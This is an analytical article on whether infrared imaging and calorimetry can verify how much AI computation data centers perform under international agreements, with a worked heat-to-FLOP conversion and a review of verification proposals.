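# Infrared imaging and calorimetry as measures of AI computation

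## Why computing gives off heat and why verifiers want to measure it

Almost all the electricity a data center uses leaves it as heat. That heat is a sign of large-scale computing and may also be a measure of how much is going on, so it interests researchers who study how states or companies might check each other's compliance with rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Thermal infrared imaging estimates the temperatures of surfaces from the infrared radiation they emit, and a satellite or an aircraft can do this from a distance. Calorimetry measures heat itself, which at a data center means the heat per second that coolant carries out of the facility. Proposals for AI verification often recommend infrared imaging, though researchers have rarely tested it on data centers, and there has been almost no discussion of calorimetry for AI computing.

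### Power, energy and heat

Power is the rate at which energy flows, so it shows how hard a site is running at a given moment, while energy shows how much the site has used over a period. A megawatt is a million watts, or a million joules per second, and a megawatt-hour is the energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. *Data Center Heat Reuse* (Jagdale and Aljbour, 2024) reports that Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, captures about 100,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year and supplies it to the local district heating network. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average is about 11.4 megawatts. The annual total doesn't show whether the site delivered 11.4 megawatts all year or twice that for six months.

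A computer turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, because energy is conserved and a server does no lasting mechanical work and stores almost no energy. A kilowatt-hour of electricity put into a computer therefore comes out as a kilowatt-hour of heat, as Data Center Dynamics' *Combining heat and compute* explains. The signals that carry the computer's answers out of the building hold very little energy. *Energy Efficiency* (Bellman, 2019), an engineer's post to a mailing list for network operators, gives an informal estimate that at least 99% of a data center's electricity becomes heat inside it. The rest leaves as light and electricity in network cables, or as noise, and warms something else later. The Uptime Institute's *Heat reuse* (2023) likewise states that "almost all" of the energy becomes heat. Neither source reports a measurement, but one is hardly necessary, since the claim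 rests on conservation of energy and the lack of any other way for much energy to leave.

Engineers use the same principle to write a heat balance, in which the energy entering a bounded system equals the energy leaving it plus the change in the energy stored inside. Some data centers fill tanks with chilled water at quiet times and draw on them at busy ones, so the heat leaving the site in a particular hour may differ from the electricity that entered in that hour, though the totals match over a long enough period.

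Physics also sets a minimum for the heat that computing gives off, though real chips give off far more. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that reliably erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023) takes this result as its starting point. At room temperature the minimum is 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), which also reports that chips of the time had up to a billion logic gates and gave off as much as 100 watts. If such a chip runs at a billion cycles per second, each gate accounts for about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cycle, some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. Much of the excess comes from moving signals around the chip. Conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters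 that boost signals along them.

A verifier can't assume that a joule of heat corresponds to a roughly fixed number of operations. Chips run well above the physical minimum, so the heat per operation depends on how well engineers designed the chip, and it falls as designs improve.

### From the chip to the atmosphere

A data center has to move heat outdoors continuously, because heat that stayed in the building would soon ruin the equipment. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the usual cooling system at midsize and large sites as three loops, each passing its heat to the next.

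The loop nearest the chips sends cool air or liquid into the server racks and brings it out warm. Fans blow air over the components, while direct-to-chip liquid cooling runs coolant through metal cold plates attached to them. Many AI sites use both. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) models one fraction of such a site's computing power, mainly from the processors, as going into the liquid and the rest, from memory, storage and voltage regulators, as going into the air. Measuring only the liquid would miss the heat that goes into the air. That share may shrink, since NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, describes its Rubin platform in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* as 100% liquid-cooled.

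The warm air or liquid then passes through a heat exchanger, where it transfers its heat to a second loop, usually of chilled water. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, cools that water again and moves the heat into a third loop that runs outdoors, commonly to a cooling tower. In the tower, warm water sprays down through rising air, some of the water evaporates, and the air leaves warmer and more humid.

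A dry cooler doesn't use evaporation. It blows outside air across sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and works only if the air is cooler than the liquid has to be. This condition is easier to meet with AI hardware that runs hot. Masanet calculates that if servers accept coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can serve them without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C. For air-cooled servers, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) gives a loop temperature of only about 29°C, which summer air exceeds in many places. The same paper mentions a large data center that uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporative assistance for its other servers.

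Data centers usually release their heat into outdoor air, but some send it into a river, the sea or the ground, and others, such as one in Odense, pipe it to a heating network. Data centers doing identical work can therefore look different from above. One may have rows of fans blowing out hot air, another may have damp plumes over its cooling towers, and a third may have little on its roof.

Cooling equipment also adds heat. According to the US Federal Energy Management Program's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers*, the chiller's compressor contributes up to 20% of the heat that a cooling tower rejects. The industry tracks such overheads with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The program's page lists a PUE of 2.0 for a data center of average efficiency and 1.06 for an unusually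 efficient one at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. If a site gives off 20 megawatts in total, its computers account for 10 megawatts at a PUE of 2.0 and nearly 19 at 1.06. It therefore matters a lot where along the heat's path a verifier measures, and the accuracy of an estimate of the computers' heat from an outdoor reading depends on how well the verifier knows the overhead.

### Compute, and the rules that refer to it

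In this field, "compute" means either the amount of calculation done or the capacity to do it. The amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) warns against confusing the two and gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate. FLOP per second relates to FLOP as power relates to energy. Heat per second is evidence of how fast a site is computing, and total heat over months is evidence of how much computing it has done.

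The A100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Analysts commonly count chips of different makes in units of its successor, the H100. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, based on peak rates for 8-bit operations. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers have sold or delivered more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting the overheads of servers and buildings. Real workloads, such as training a model or answering users' requests (inference), reach only part of a chip's peak rate, and that fraction is called its utilization. Epoch AI has since proposed a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which the peak rate leaves out.

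The ratio of computing capacity to power can change substantially within a year. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the fleet's capacity. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, power rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts and estimated capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.6 kilowatts to 1.1. A verifier who applied the 2024 ratio to the 2025 fleet would have underestimated its capacity by more than a quarter.

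Regulators care about compute because it is the closest thing they have to an early, countable sign of what a model might be able to do. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Doing that much computation in ten weeks would take around 5,300 A100 chips at their peak rate, and more in practice because utilization is never perfect. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a later order revoked it in January 2025.

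Heim and Koessler argue for such thresholds. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its performance. A developer can estimate this compute before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test. And a company can't easily stay below a threshold without making a weaker model. But compute is a crude proxy for risk, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability, so Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. This seems right, and because the filter's threshold is somewhat arbitrary, some error in measuring compute is tolerable.

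The EU's AI Act already allows training compute to be indicated by variables other than a count of operations, such as estimated cost, training time and energy consumption. This provision is in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models that fall outside the automatic presumption. The annex doesn't specify how to convert energy consumption into operations.

### Why a rival's own report may not be enough

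These rules all depend on developers reporting their own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether reported figures were accurate or whether developers had reported every relevant training run. Even an honest developer has some choice about what to count, because there is no standard method for measuring training compute. For example, Heim and Koessler would leave out training done after a model's main training run, whereas Recital 111 of the AI Act includes it.

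Within one country, a regulator can make up for some of this with audits and penalties, but that is harder between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that limits its own AI development while a competitor secretly carries on may end up worse off than if it had never agreed, so states may refuse to limit themselves at all unless they can check on each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly argues that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside verification. The board adds that states and companies may see inspection as a threat to their own security, because even basic facts about location or capacity could reveal something strategic. Measuring heat is attractive partly because it exposes no model, data or code.

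In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed. Competitors who agree to slow down will each want evidence that the others are slowing down too.

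### Finding sites and measuring them

A verifier, the party that checks whether an operator or a state keeps to an agreement on AI, might use heat to find computing sites that nobody has told it about and to check how much computing goes on at declared sites. Both tasks are part of what Baker and colleagues call verifying that there are no undeclared uses of large-scale compute, which means that no actor has a hidden data center and that the use of the known ones is fully accounted for. Their framework also includes checking that developers trained and tested their models as they claimed. Heat can help little with that, since it carries no record of which model or data a chip was processing.

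The activities verifiers want to detect are large, which makes their heat easier to measure. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of power to chips, 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw between five and six megawatts, nearly all of which must leave the site as heat, day and night. Many data centers are much bigger. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* reports that the computing equipment in a modern data center commonly draws more than 30 megawatts, and that the data center gives off over 50 times as much heat per square foot as an office.

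Infrared imaging suits the search for undeclared sites because it requires no permission and no prior knowledge of their location. Ansari, among others, proposes this use. But an infrared image shows how warm surfaces are, and many things besides AI accelerators warm a roof or a cooling unit. Estimating megawatts from surface temperature requires further assumptions, and estimating compute from megawatts requires more.

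Calorimetry measures heat flow directly, from the coolant's flow rate and how much the coolant warms between entering and leaving. It also lets the verifier check the electricity meter, because the two readings must agree after accounting for stored heat and heat that leaves by other routes. But it requires instruments on the pipes, so the verifier must already know about the site and have the operator's permission, which rules out using it on hidden data centers.

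Infrared imaging can also help verifiers monitor sites that have been declared. A verifier could take infrared images of a declared site every week to see whether cooling units that the operator says are idle have come on. Calorimetry is only useful for buildings the verifier already knows about.

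## What AI verification proposals say about heat, and what they cite

Proposals for AI verification recommend infrared imaging mainly for finding data centers that a state has not declared, but they cite little evidence for it. A 2024 paper calls infrared imaging promising but includes no measurement or calculation, and the one work it cites on the heat of computing hardware is a review of ways to reuse data centers' waste heat. A later report rates infrared satellites as highly feasible and lists only the 2024 paper as previous work. The idea may be good, since data centers give off a great deal of heat, but that doesn't establish that a satellite would detect the heat or that an analyst could tell it from the heat of other buildings.

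### From satellite photographs to infrared

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, supports satellite monitoring of AI sites by analogy with nuclear verification. He lists satellite images among the ways to detect a site where a state keeps advanced chips but which it hasn't declared as a data center, along with monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centers need. He also suggests using satellites to detect undeclared construction at declared data centers, where an operator might add secret rooms. Ordinary photographs can show such construction without measuring heat.

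Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten verification methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They place remote sensing among the "national technical means", which a state can use without the other side's consent. They call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers because graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators) and other computing hardware produce large heat signatures that are difficult to mask, so they suggest infrared could reveal a large computing site hidden from ordinary cameras.

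Wasil and colleagues make this argument in two sentences, and their only citation supports the point that computing hardware gives off a lot of heat, which is certainly true. They give no source for the claim that the heat is difficult to mask, and their table of evasion techniques suggests that a determined state might mask it by putting a data center underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. They also don't estimate how much warmer a data center would look than a warehouse or a factory, which an analyst would need to know before searching a whole country for data centers.

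Their precedents concern satellite imagery in general. Citing Baker, they say the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Their other example is the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. The success at Lop Nur is a poor guide to whether infrared would find a data center inside an existing factory, because tunneling and drilling change how a place looks, while such a data center might change hardly anything except the temperature of the roof and cooling units.

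Wasil and colleagues are more cautious about detecting hidden data centers through their electricity use, which they describe as plausible in theory but unproven in practice. For satellite imagery, the only limitation they list is that an operator could build underground or use camouflage. Infrared detection of data centers seems equally unproven, since they report no trial of it either. They present the paper as an initial step, not a systematic review. Two sentences in a survey of ten methods can't present much evidence, and later readers would be wrong to treat them as a finding.

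### What the cited review contains

The proposals cite *Waste heat recoveries in data centers* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) for the heat of computing hardware. It is a literature review by building and energy engineers of ways to use data centers' heat, such as warming nearby homes, supplying district heating networks and driving cooling machines. It compares the savings in energy, money and carbon emissions that other researchers have reported. The review is a reasonable source for the fact that data centers produce a lot of heat. It quotes an estimate that the data center industry produced 56 terawatt-hours of waste heat in 2016, an average of more than six gigawatts.

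The review also gives typical temperatures for the air and liquid that carry the heat. In data centers that cool whole rooms with air, the air returns from the servers at 25 to 47°C, and the coolant in the condenser, where a refrigeration machine releases its heat, is at 40 to 50°C. Where liquid cools the servers directly, the water returns at 50 to 60°C. These are temperatures inside ducts and pipes, but a satellite can image only the outside of a roof or cooling unit, so none of the review's figures can replace an infrared measurement.

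Yuan and colleagues identify low temperature as the main difficulty with using this heat. Servers have to stay fairly cool, so an operator often needs a heat pump to raise their waste heat to a useful temperature. The low temperature also matters for infrared imaging, because a site can release many megawatts by warming a large volume of air or water by a few degrees. The citation supports the claim that data centers release a lot of heat, but that alone doesn't determine how conspicuous a site would be.

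The review contains evidence on both sides of the question of whether heat is difficult to mask. Several of the data centers it describes send heat somewhere other than the air above them. Stockholm Data Parks in Sweden supplies enough to heat 2,500 apartments, and a data center at the Uspenski Cathedral in Helsinki has warmed water for nearby homes. The operators did this to save energy, but a state could use the same pipes to make a site less visible. Yuan and colleagues also describe research on storing heat in boreholes, which could absorb some of it in seasons when heating isn't needed.

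This would be harder at large sites. The review describes a study of a data center in Harbin, China, whose cooling system could provide 72 megawatts of heat, while the buildings it might have served needed less than 16. At full capacity, nearly four-fifths of the heat would have needed another outlet. Wasil and colleagues may well be right that heat from a very large site is difficult to hide, but showing this would require working out where the heat could go at a particular site and how much each outlet could take.

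### How later reports treat the claim

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) goes further than Wasil and colleagues by giving each proposed mechanism a rough feasibility rating and an estimate of the research time it needs. Infrared satellites get a high rating and an estimate of less than a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research. The only previous work they list on infrared satellites is by Wasil and colleagues, though they mark the list as non-comprehensive.

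They do add one new idea, looking for a narrow daily range of temperature, presumably because most buildings warm up in the day and cool down at night, while a data center gives off heat around the clock and so should cool less. This is better than looking for anything warm, because someone could test it by comparing day and night images of known data centers and other large buildings to see whether the temperature ranges differ enough to separate them. Until someone does, the narrow range is a prediction, and a cold store or a chemical plant that runs all night might also show it.

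The high rating seems slightly inconsistent with the rest of the report. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centers. Advanced chips are easier to follow because only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart expect covert sites to be difficult to detect, and they worry that developers will learn to spread one training run over many sites, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips at each. "Feasible" may mean only that a verifier could start using the method soon, since infrared satellites already exist. A verifier deciding how far to rely on infrared would still need to know whether the search is likely to find anything.

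Baker and colleagues are more restrained. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They place satellite images outside the six, among less robust supplements. They say infrared images could help to find hidden sites, especially in combination with inspections. This is also an assertion, but the link with inspections makes it more plausible, because if inspectors can visit a suspicious building, the image only has to give them a reason to go.

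Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count satellite imagery among the techniques a state can use unilaterally. They expect these techniques to show broadly what another state is doing, such as how much it is investing in computing or power infrastructure, but not to reveal much about the computations themselves. They therefore rely mainly on cooperation between the two sides and on controls over hardware. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, verifiers would have to track small sites as well as large ones, and each small site would have less heat to detect.

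*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) classifies the policies in eight AI verification proposals, including those of Wasil et al., Scher and Thiergart, Baker et al., and Harack et al. Six of the eight include satellite surveillance, but the paper puts visual and infrared satellites in the same category, so its count doesn't show how many support infrared. Its own limits on the size of site that a satellite could find are based on the appearance of cooling equipment, not on measurements of its heat.

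Experts probably do agree, at least about satellites, but the six of eight proposals that suggest this are not independent judgments. Aaron Scher is an author of three of them, and Miles Brundage is an author of two, those led by Baker and by Harack. The field is small, and people read and comment on each other's drafts. There is nothing improper in that, but an idea can appear in many reports without anyone having checked it again.

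Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimated how much a large data center on the seabed would warm the surface of the sea, and concluded that thermal detection was unlikely outside shallow, calm water. Their result doesn't apply on land, where most data centers release their heat into the air. A single search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026, for infrared detection of concealed AI data centers, found no equivalent calculation for a site on land. One search can easily miss a paper, and it would not find secret work by intelligence agencies.

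### Calorimetry in the proposals

That query didn't cover calorimetry, either by that name or as coolant heat metering, thermal power monitoring or heat balance, so it is no evidence that the idea is new. Several of the proposals list many methods, which gives some indication of how much attention calorimetry has had.

Wasil and colleagues don't include heat measurement. Their method of energy monitoring uses electricity data, which a state might obtain by spying on another's grid or by installing devices to measure grid activity. Their inspectors would check chips, activity logs, security measures and records of training runs, but not the heat in the cooling system. Koopmanschap and Barten have no separate category for heat measurement either. For monitoring known sites, they list inspectors, cameras, on-chip devices, and off-chip devices that measure power and network traffic. Because they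 group similar policies together, one of the eight proposals they cover could mention a heat meter that doesn't appear in their tables.

The closest fit is the layer of physical sensors that Baker and colleagues propose. A data center declares what its chips have been doing, and the verifier checks some of the declared work on separate, secured computers. These checks can show that the declared work is genuine, but not that the declaration is complete. To test completeness, the verifier uses the sensor readings to estimate how much computing the site did in total and checks whether the declared work adds up to that amount. Any shortfall could be computing that the operator left out.

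Baker and colleagues give power meters as their example of a suitable sensor, but they list designing appropriate sensors, or identifying existing ones, among the problems that researchers still have to solve. A meter that measures the heat in the coolant looks like a natural candidate. It would supply much the same information as a power meter, and a verifier could attach it to the pipes without touching the chips. As with a power meter, the verifier would still need to know how much computing to expect from each unit of energy, which Baker and colleagues regard as an open problem.

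This overlap may be one reason calorimetry has received so little attention. If a verifier can install a reliable electricity meter, a heat meter adds little to the estimate of computing. It becomes useful when the verifier doubts the electricity reading. Wasil and colleagues include one such case in their list of evasion techniques, in which a state puts a data center inside a power plant. Grid records might then show nothing unusual, because the electricity never reaches the grid. The computers would still need cooling, and a meter on their coolant would register the heat wherever the electricity came from. That could stop an operator from understating power use at a declared site.

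Engineers who study heat reuse already consider how much heat a data center can deliver. One study reviewed by Yuan and colleagues estimated that selling a liquid-cooled data center's heat to an indoor swimming pool would be worth €330,000 over 15 years, which depends on the amount of heat available. A verifier would want to know how much computing had produced that heat, rather than what it was worth to the pool.

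## Converting heat into an estimate of computation

A verifier who knows how much heat a data center gives off can try to work back to the computing that produced it. Dividing the facility's heat by its PUE gives the power of the computing equipment. Dividing that by the power per working chip, including the chip's share of the server around it, gives the number of active chips. Multiplying the number of chips by one chip's peak rate, by utilization and by time gives FLOP. In one line:

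FLOP = *H* / (PUE × *P*) × *R* × *u* × *t*

Here *H* is the facility's heat in watts, *P* the power per active chip in watts, *R* the chip's peak rate in FLOP per second, *u* the utilization and *t* the time in seconds. Epoch AI reverses the first part of this calculation to estimate the power a known cluster needs. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 1.82 to cover other hardware (such as processors, network switches and storage), and by PUE.

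### Who can know each term

The verifier can measure *H* at the site, subject to errors in the flow and temperature meters, and get *t* by leaving the meters running.

The operator usually knows the PUE, since measuring it takes only one meter on the whole facility and another on the computing equipment. A verifier who has to guess it may be substantially wrong. Epoch AI cites 2023 averages of 1.14 for specialized AI facilities and 1.43 for all US data centers. If a site's PUE is 1.14, a verifier who assumes 1.43 would underestimate the computers' heat by about a fifth. PUE also rises in hot weather, when chillers use more power, so an annual average may be inaccurate for a reading taken in summer.

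Manufacturers publish the maximum power a server can draw, but measuring what it usually draws requires a meter on the server. The operator may have one, and the verifier could test a server of the same model elsewhere. The verifier can find the chips' peak rate of computation in data sheets if it knows which chips are in the building and which number format they are using.

Utilization is the hardest term to estimate from outside, because it depends on the software as well as the chips. Baker and colleagues frame the problem as predicting, from a description of the workload and the cluster, how close the chips should get to their peak and how much power they should draw at that level.

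### A worked example

Suppose a site's computers give off 10 megawatts of heat for 30 days, and the verifier knows they are H100 servers. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum power for a DGX H100, a server with eight of these chips. That is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, so 10 megawatts would run about 7,800 chips.

The peak rate is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) for the 16-bit formats common in AI training. An asterisk marks this as the rate with sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half the model's weights are zero. Developers don't ordinarily train models this way, and without sparsity the rate is about 989 teraFLOPS.

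If we assume 40% utilization, 7,800 chips perform 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. That is a little under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The estimate crosses that threshold if the verifier uses the server's measured power instead of its rated power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined measurements from one eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark results from clusters of up to 64 servers. The training run that drew the most power averaged 7.79 kilowatts per server, 76% of the rated power. At that power, 10 megawatts would run about 10,300 chips, which raises the estimate to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

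Using the rated power therefore makes a verifier undercount chips, which could hide a violation. Newkirk and colleagues predict that each server in an example cluster of 20,000 H100s training a model for 90 days would draw 7.3 kilowatts. A verifier who measured that cluster's heat perfectly but divided it by the rated 10.2 kilowatts per server would conclude that the cluster had about 14,300 chips.

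Their own model predicts a run's energy use with an average error of about 11%, compared with 27% for estimates from the chips' rated power and 37% for estimates from the server's. But the model predicts power from computation, and it would work badly in reverse because power levels off as the amount of computation in each training step grows. On the flat part of the curve, a slight difference in power corresponds to a very large difference in computation. The curve also gives computation per step, so even a perfect reading of it wouldn't give a rate per second.

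### Which assumptions matter most

The table keeps the heat at 10 megawatts for 30 days and varies the other assumptions. The rows for newer chips draw on several sources. NVIDIA lists its DGX B200 server, which has eight chips of the generation after the H100, at about 14.3 kilowatts.

*FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) gives the B200's rates without sparsity as 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit formats and twice that in 8-bit formats. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips from Rubin, its 2026 generation. The table uses a tenth of that site and assumes that the 100 megawatts is power for computing and that the listed rates exclude sparsity.

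| Assumption | FLOP in 30 days | Compared with the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilization, rated power | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Same, at 7.79 kilowatts per server | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| Same as the first row, at 20% utilization | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 |
| Same as the first row, at 60% utilization | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| B200, 16-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
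| B200, 8-bit | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 18 |

If the verifier doesn't know which chips a site has, the chip generation and the number format together account for most of the error. The same heat could represent 18 times as much computation if it came from 4-bit work on Rubin chips rather than 16-bit work on H100s. The true gap may be smaller, because both figures assume 40% utilization, and memory and networks may be too slow to sustain that with the fastest formats.

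Once the verifier knows the chip and the format, utilization is the largest source of error. Suppose the verifier knows the heat to within 5%, the PUE to within 10%, the power per chip to within 15% and the utilization to within a third. If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 38%. Even a perfect heat meter would leave the total at about 38%, so a better meter would barely improve an estimate of FLOP, though it would help a verifier who only wanted to know the energy.

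Utilization is also ambiguous because chips often repeat calculations during training when storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures can be accurate, since the first counts the operations the model requires and the second counts all the operations the hardware carried out, including the repeated ones, which also produce heat. A verifier comparing heat with a declaration has to use the same count for both, or an ordinary memory-saving technique will look like a 50% discrepancy.

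### Why the same heat can come from different amounts of computing

The power per chip, the peak rate and the utilization together determine the energy per operation, which is 3.2 picojoules per FLOP in the worked example (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Dividing the computers' total energy by this figure gives the same 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The conversion relies on a steady energy per operation, but in practice it isn't very steady.

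Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write a chip's power as *rF* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation adds, and *P*₀ is the power that the chip and its surroundings draw regardless of *F*. Measuring heat gives only the total. To find *F*, a verifier would also need to know both *P*₀ and *r*.

The fixed part is substantial. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, about a tenth of the 696 watts it averaged at the peak of a stress test. The share is higher for a whole server, because its processors, memory and fans keep running. The Brookhaven server drew 1.8 kilowatts idle, about a fifth of the 8.4 kilowatts it drew under a stress test. Ten megawatts of heat could come from about 44,000 idle H100s in servers like this one, doing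 no useful calculation. An operator would have little reason to run a site that way for long, but many sites have some idle servers at any given time, and their heat inflates the estimate.

Moving data also takes energy. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which models the energy of inference on H100s, uses 0.52 picojoules for each 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 picojoules for each bit moved to or from the chip's main memory. At that rate, fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules. When a language model produces text for a single user, the chip fetches each weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which together take about 1 picojoule. Counting only the fetch and the arithmetic, the energy is about 94 picojoules per FLOP. If the chip serves 256 users at once, one fetch supplies 512 operations, and the energy falls to about 0.9 picojoules per FLOP. These figures are calculated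 from the paper's coefficients and leave out other memory traffic, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so it would still be large even if the figures were fairly inaccurate.

Work is memory-bound when the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. In one such run by Newkirk and colleagues, an image-recognition model trained on small batches of pictures. The server averaged 4.6 kilowatts, compared with 5.76 kilowatts when the batches were eight times larger. They excluded the small-batch run from their final model because its relation between power and computing was so different, but a verifier can't exclude a site for that reason.

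The energy per operation also depends on voltage and, indirectly, on clock speed. Each time a transistor circuit switches, it uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. A faster clock raises the power and the number of operations together, so it has no direct effect on *r*, but chips need a higher voltage to run faster. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that voltage varies by about 10% in either direction, so an operation at the top of the range takes about 1.5 times as much energy as one at the bottom. They based this on the known physics of chips because they couldn't fix the clock speed on the computing platform they used.

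### What cooling changes

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compares two servers with eight H100s each, one cooled by fans and the other by direct-to-chip liquid cooling, with a smaller set of fans for the remaining parts. In a two-hour stress test using 64-bit arithmetic, the air-cooled server gave off more heat and did less computing. It drew 8.16 kilowatts and performed 46 teraFLOPS per chip, while the liquid-cooled server drew 6.99 kilowatts and performed 54. Dividing each server's power by the combined rate of its eight chips gives 22 picojoules per FLOP for the air-cooled server and 16 for the liquid-cooled one.

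The air-cooled chips reached 72°C, while the others stayed at or below 50°C. Latif and colleagues think the cooler chips were able to run at higher clock speeds. This is plausible, but they didn't record clock speeds, so it remains a guess.

The stress test exaggerates the effect of cooling on speed. When Latif and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the two servers worked at almost the same rate, 35 to 39 teraFLOPS per chip. The liquid-cooled server still drew 1.1 to 1.2 kilowatts less, and it used 17 to 18 picojoules per operation, compared with 21 to 22 for the air-cooled server. The chips account for less than 0.2 kilowatts of the difference in power, and they attribute the rest mainly to fans. Fans may not explain all of it, because the servers also had different processors, with 48 cores in the liquid-cooled server and 64 in the air-cooled one.

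The measurements covered only the servers, and the liquid-cooled one relies more on pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. PUE counts fans inside a server as computing equipment but pumps outside it as overhead, which can make liquid cooling look worse than it is. Suppose an air-cooled server draws 6.2 kilowatts, a liquid-cooled one draws 5.2 for the same work, and each needs one more kilowatt of cooling from the building. The PUE is 1.16 for the air-cooled server and 1.19 for the liquid-cooled one, so the liquid-cooled server looks less efficient even though it uses a kilowatt less. Dividing the measured heat by PUE removes the building's overhead but not the heat from the server's own fans.

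The fine-tuning results are a bigger problem for the conversion than the difference between the two servers. Both ran at less than 4% of the H100's 16-bit peak, while the monitoring software reported the chips as 93 to 96% utilized. The software measures the share of time a chip is active, regardless of how fast it is working. A verifier who took "95% utilization" from an operator's records and put it into the formula would overestimate the computation by a factor of more than 20. Using the worked example's 40% would still give far too high an estimate, since 10 megawatts used for 30 days on this kind of work would yield only 1.2 to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning on a single server with small batches is probably an extreme case, and a developer training a large model has strong financial reasons to use its chips more efficiently.

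Latif and colleagues also trained three models that process video and text, and they list rates of 0.1 to 1.1 teraFLOPS per chip for these models. If those are rates per second, each operation took about 40 to 240 times as much energy as in the language runs. The chips were busy most of the time, so such low numbers may instead be operation counts for one pass through the model, and using them for a conversion would be unwise.

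### Energy per operation and the physical minimum

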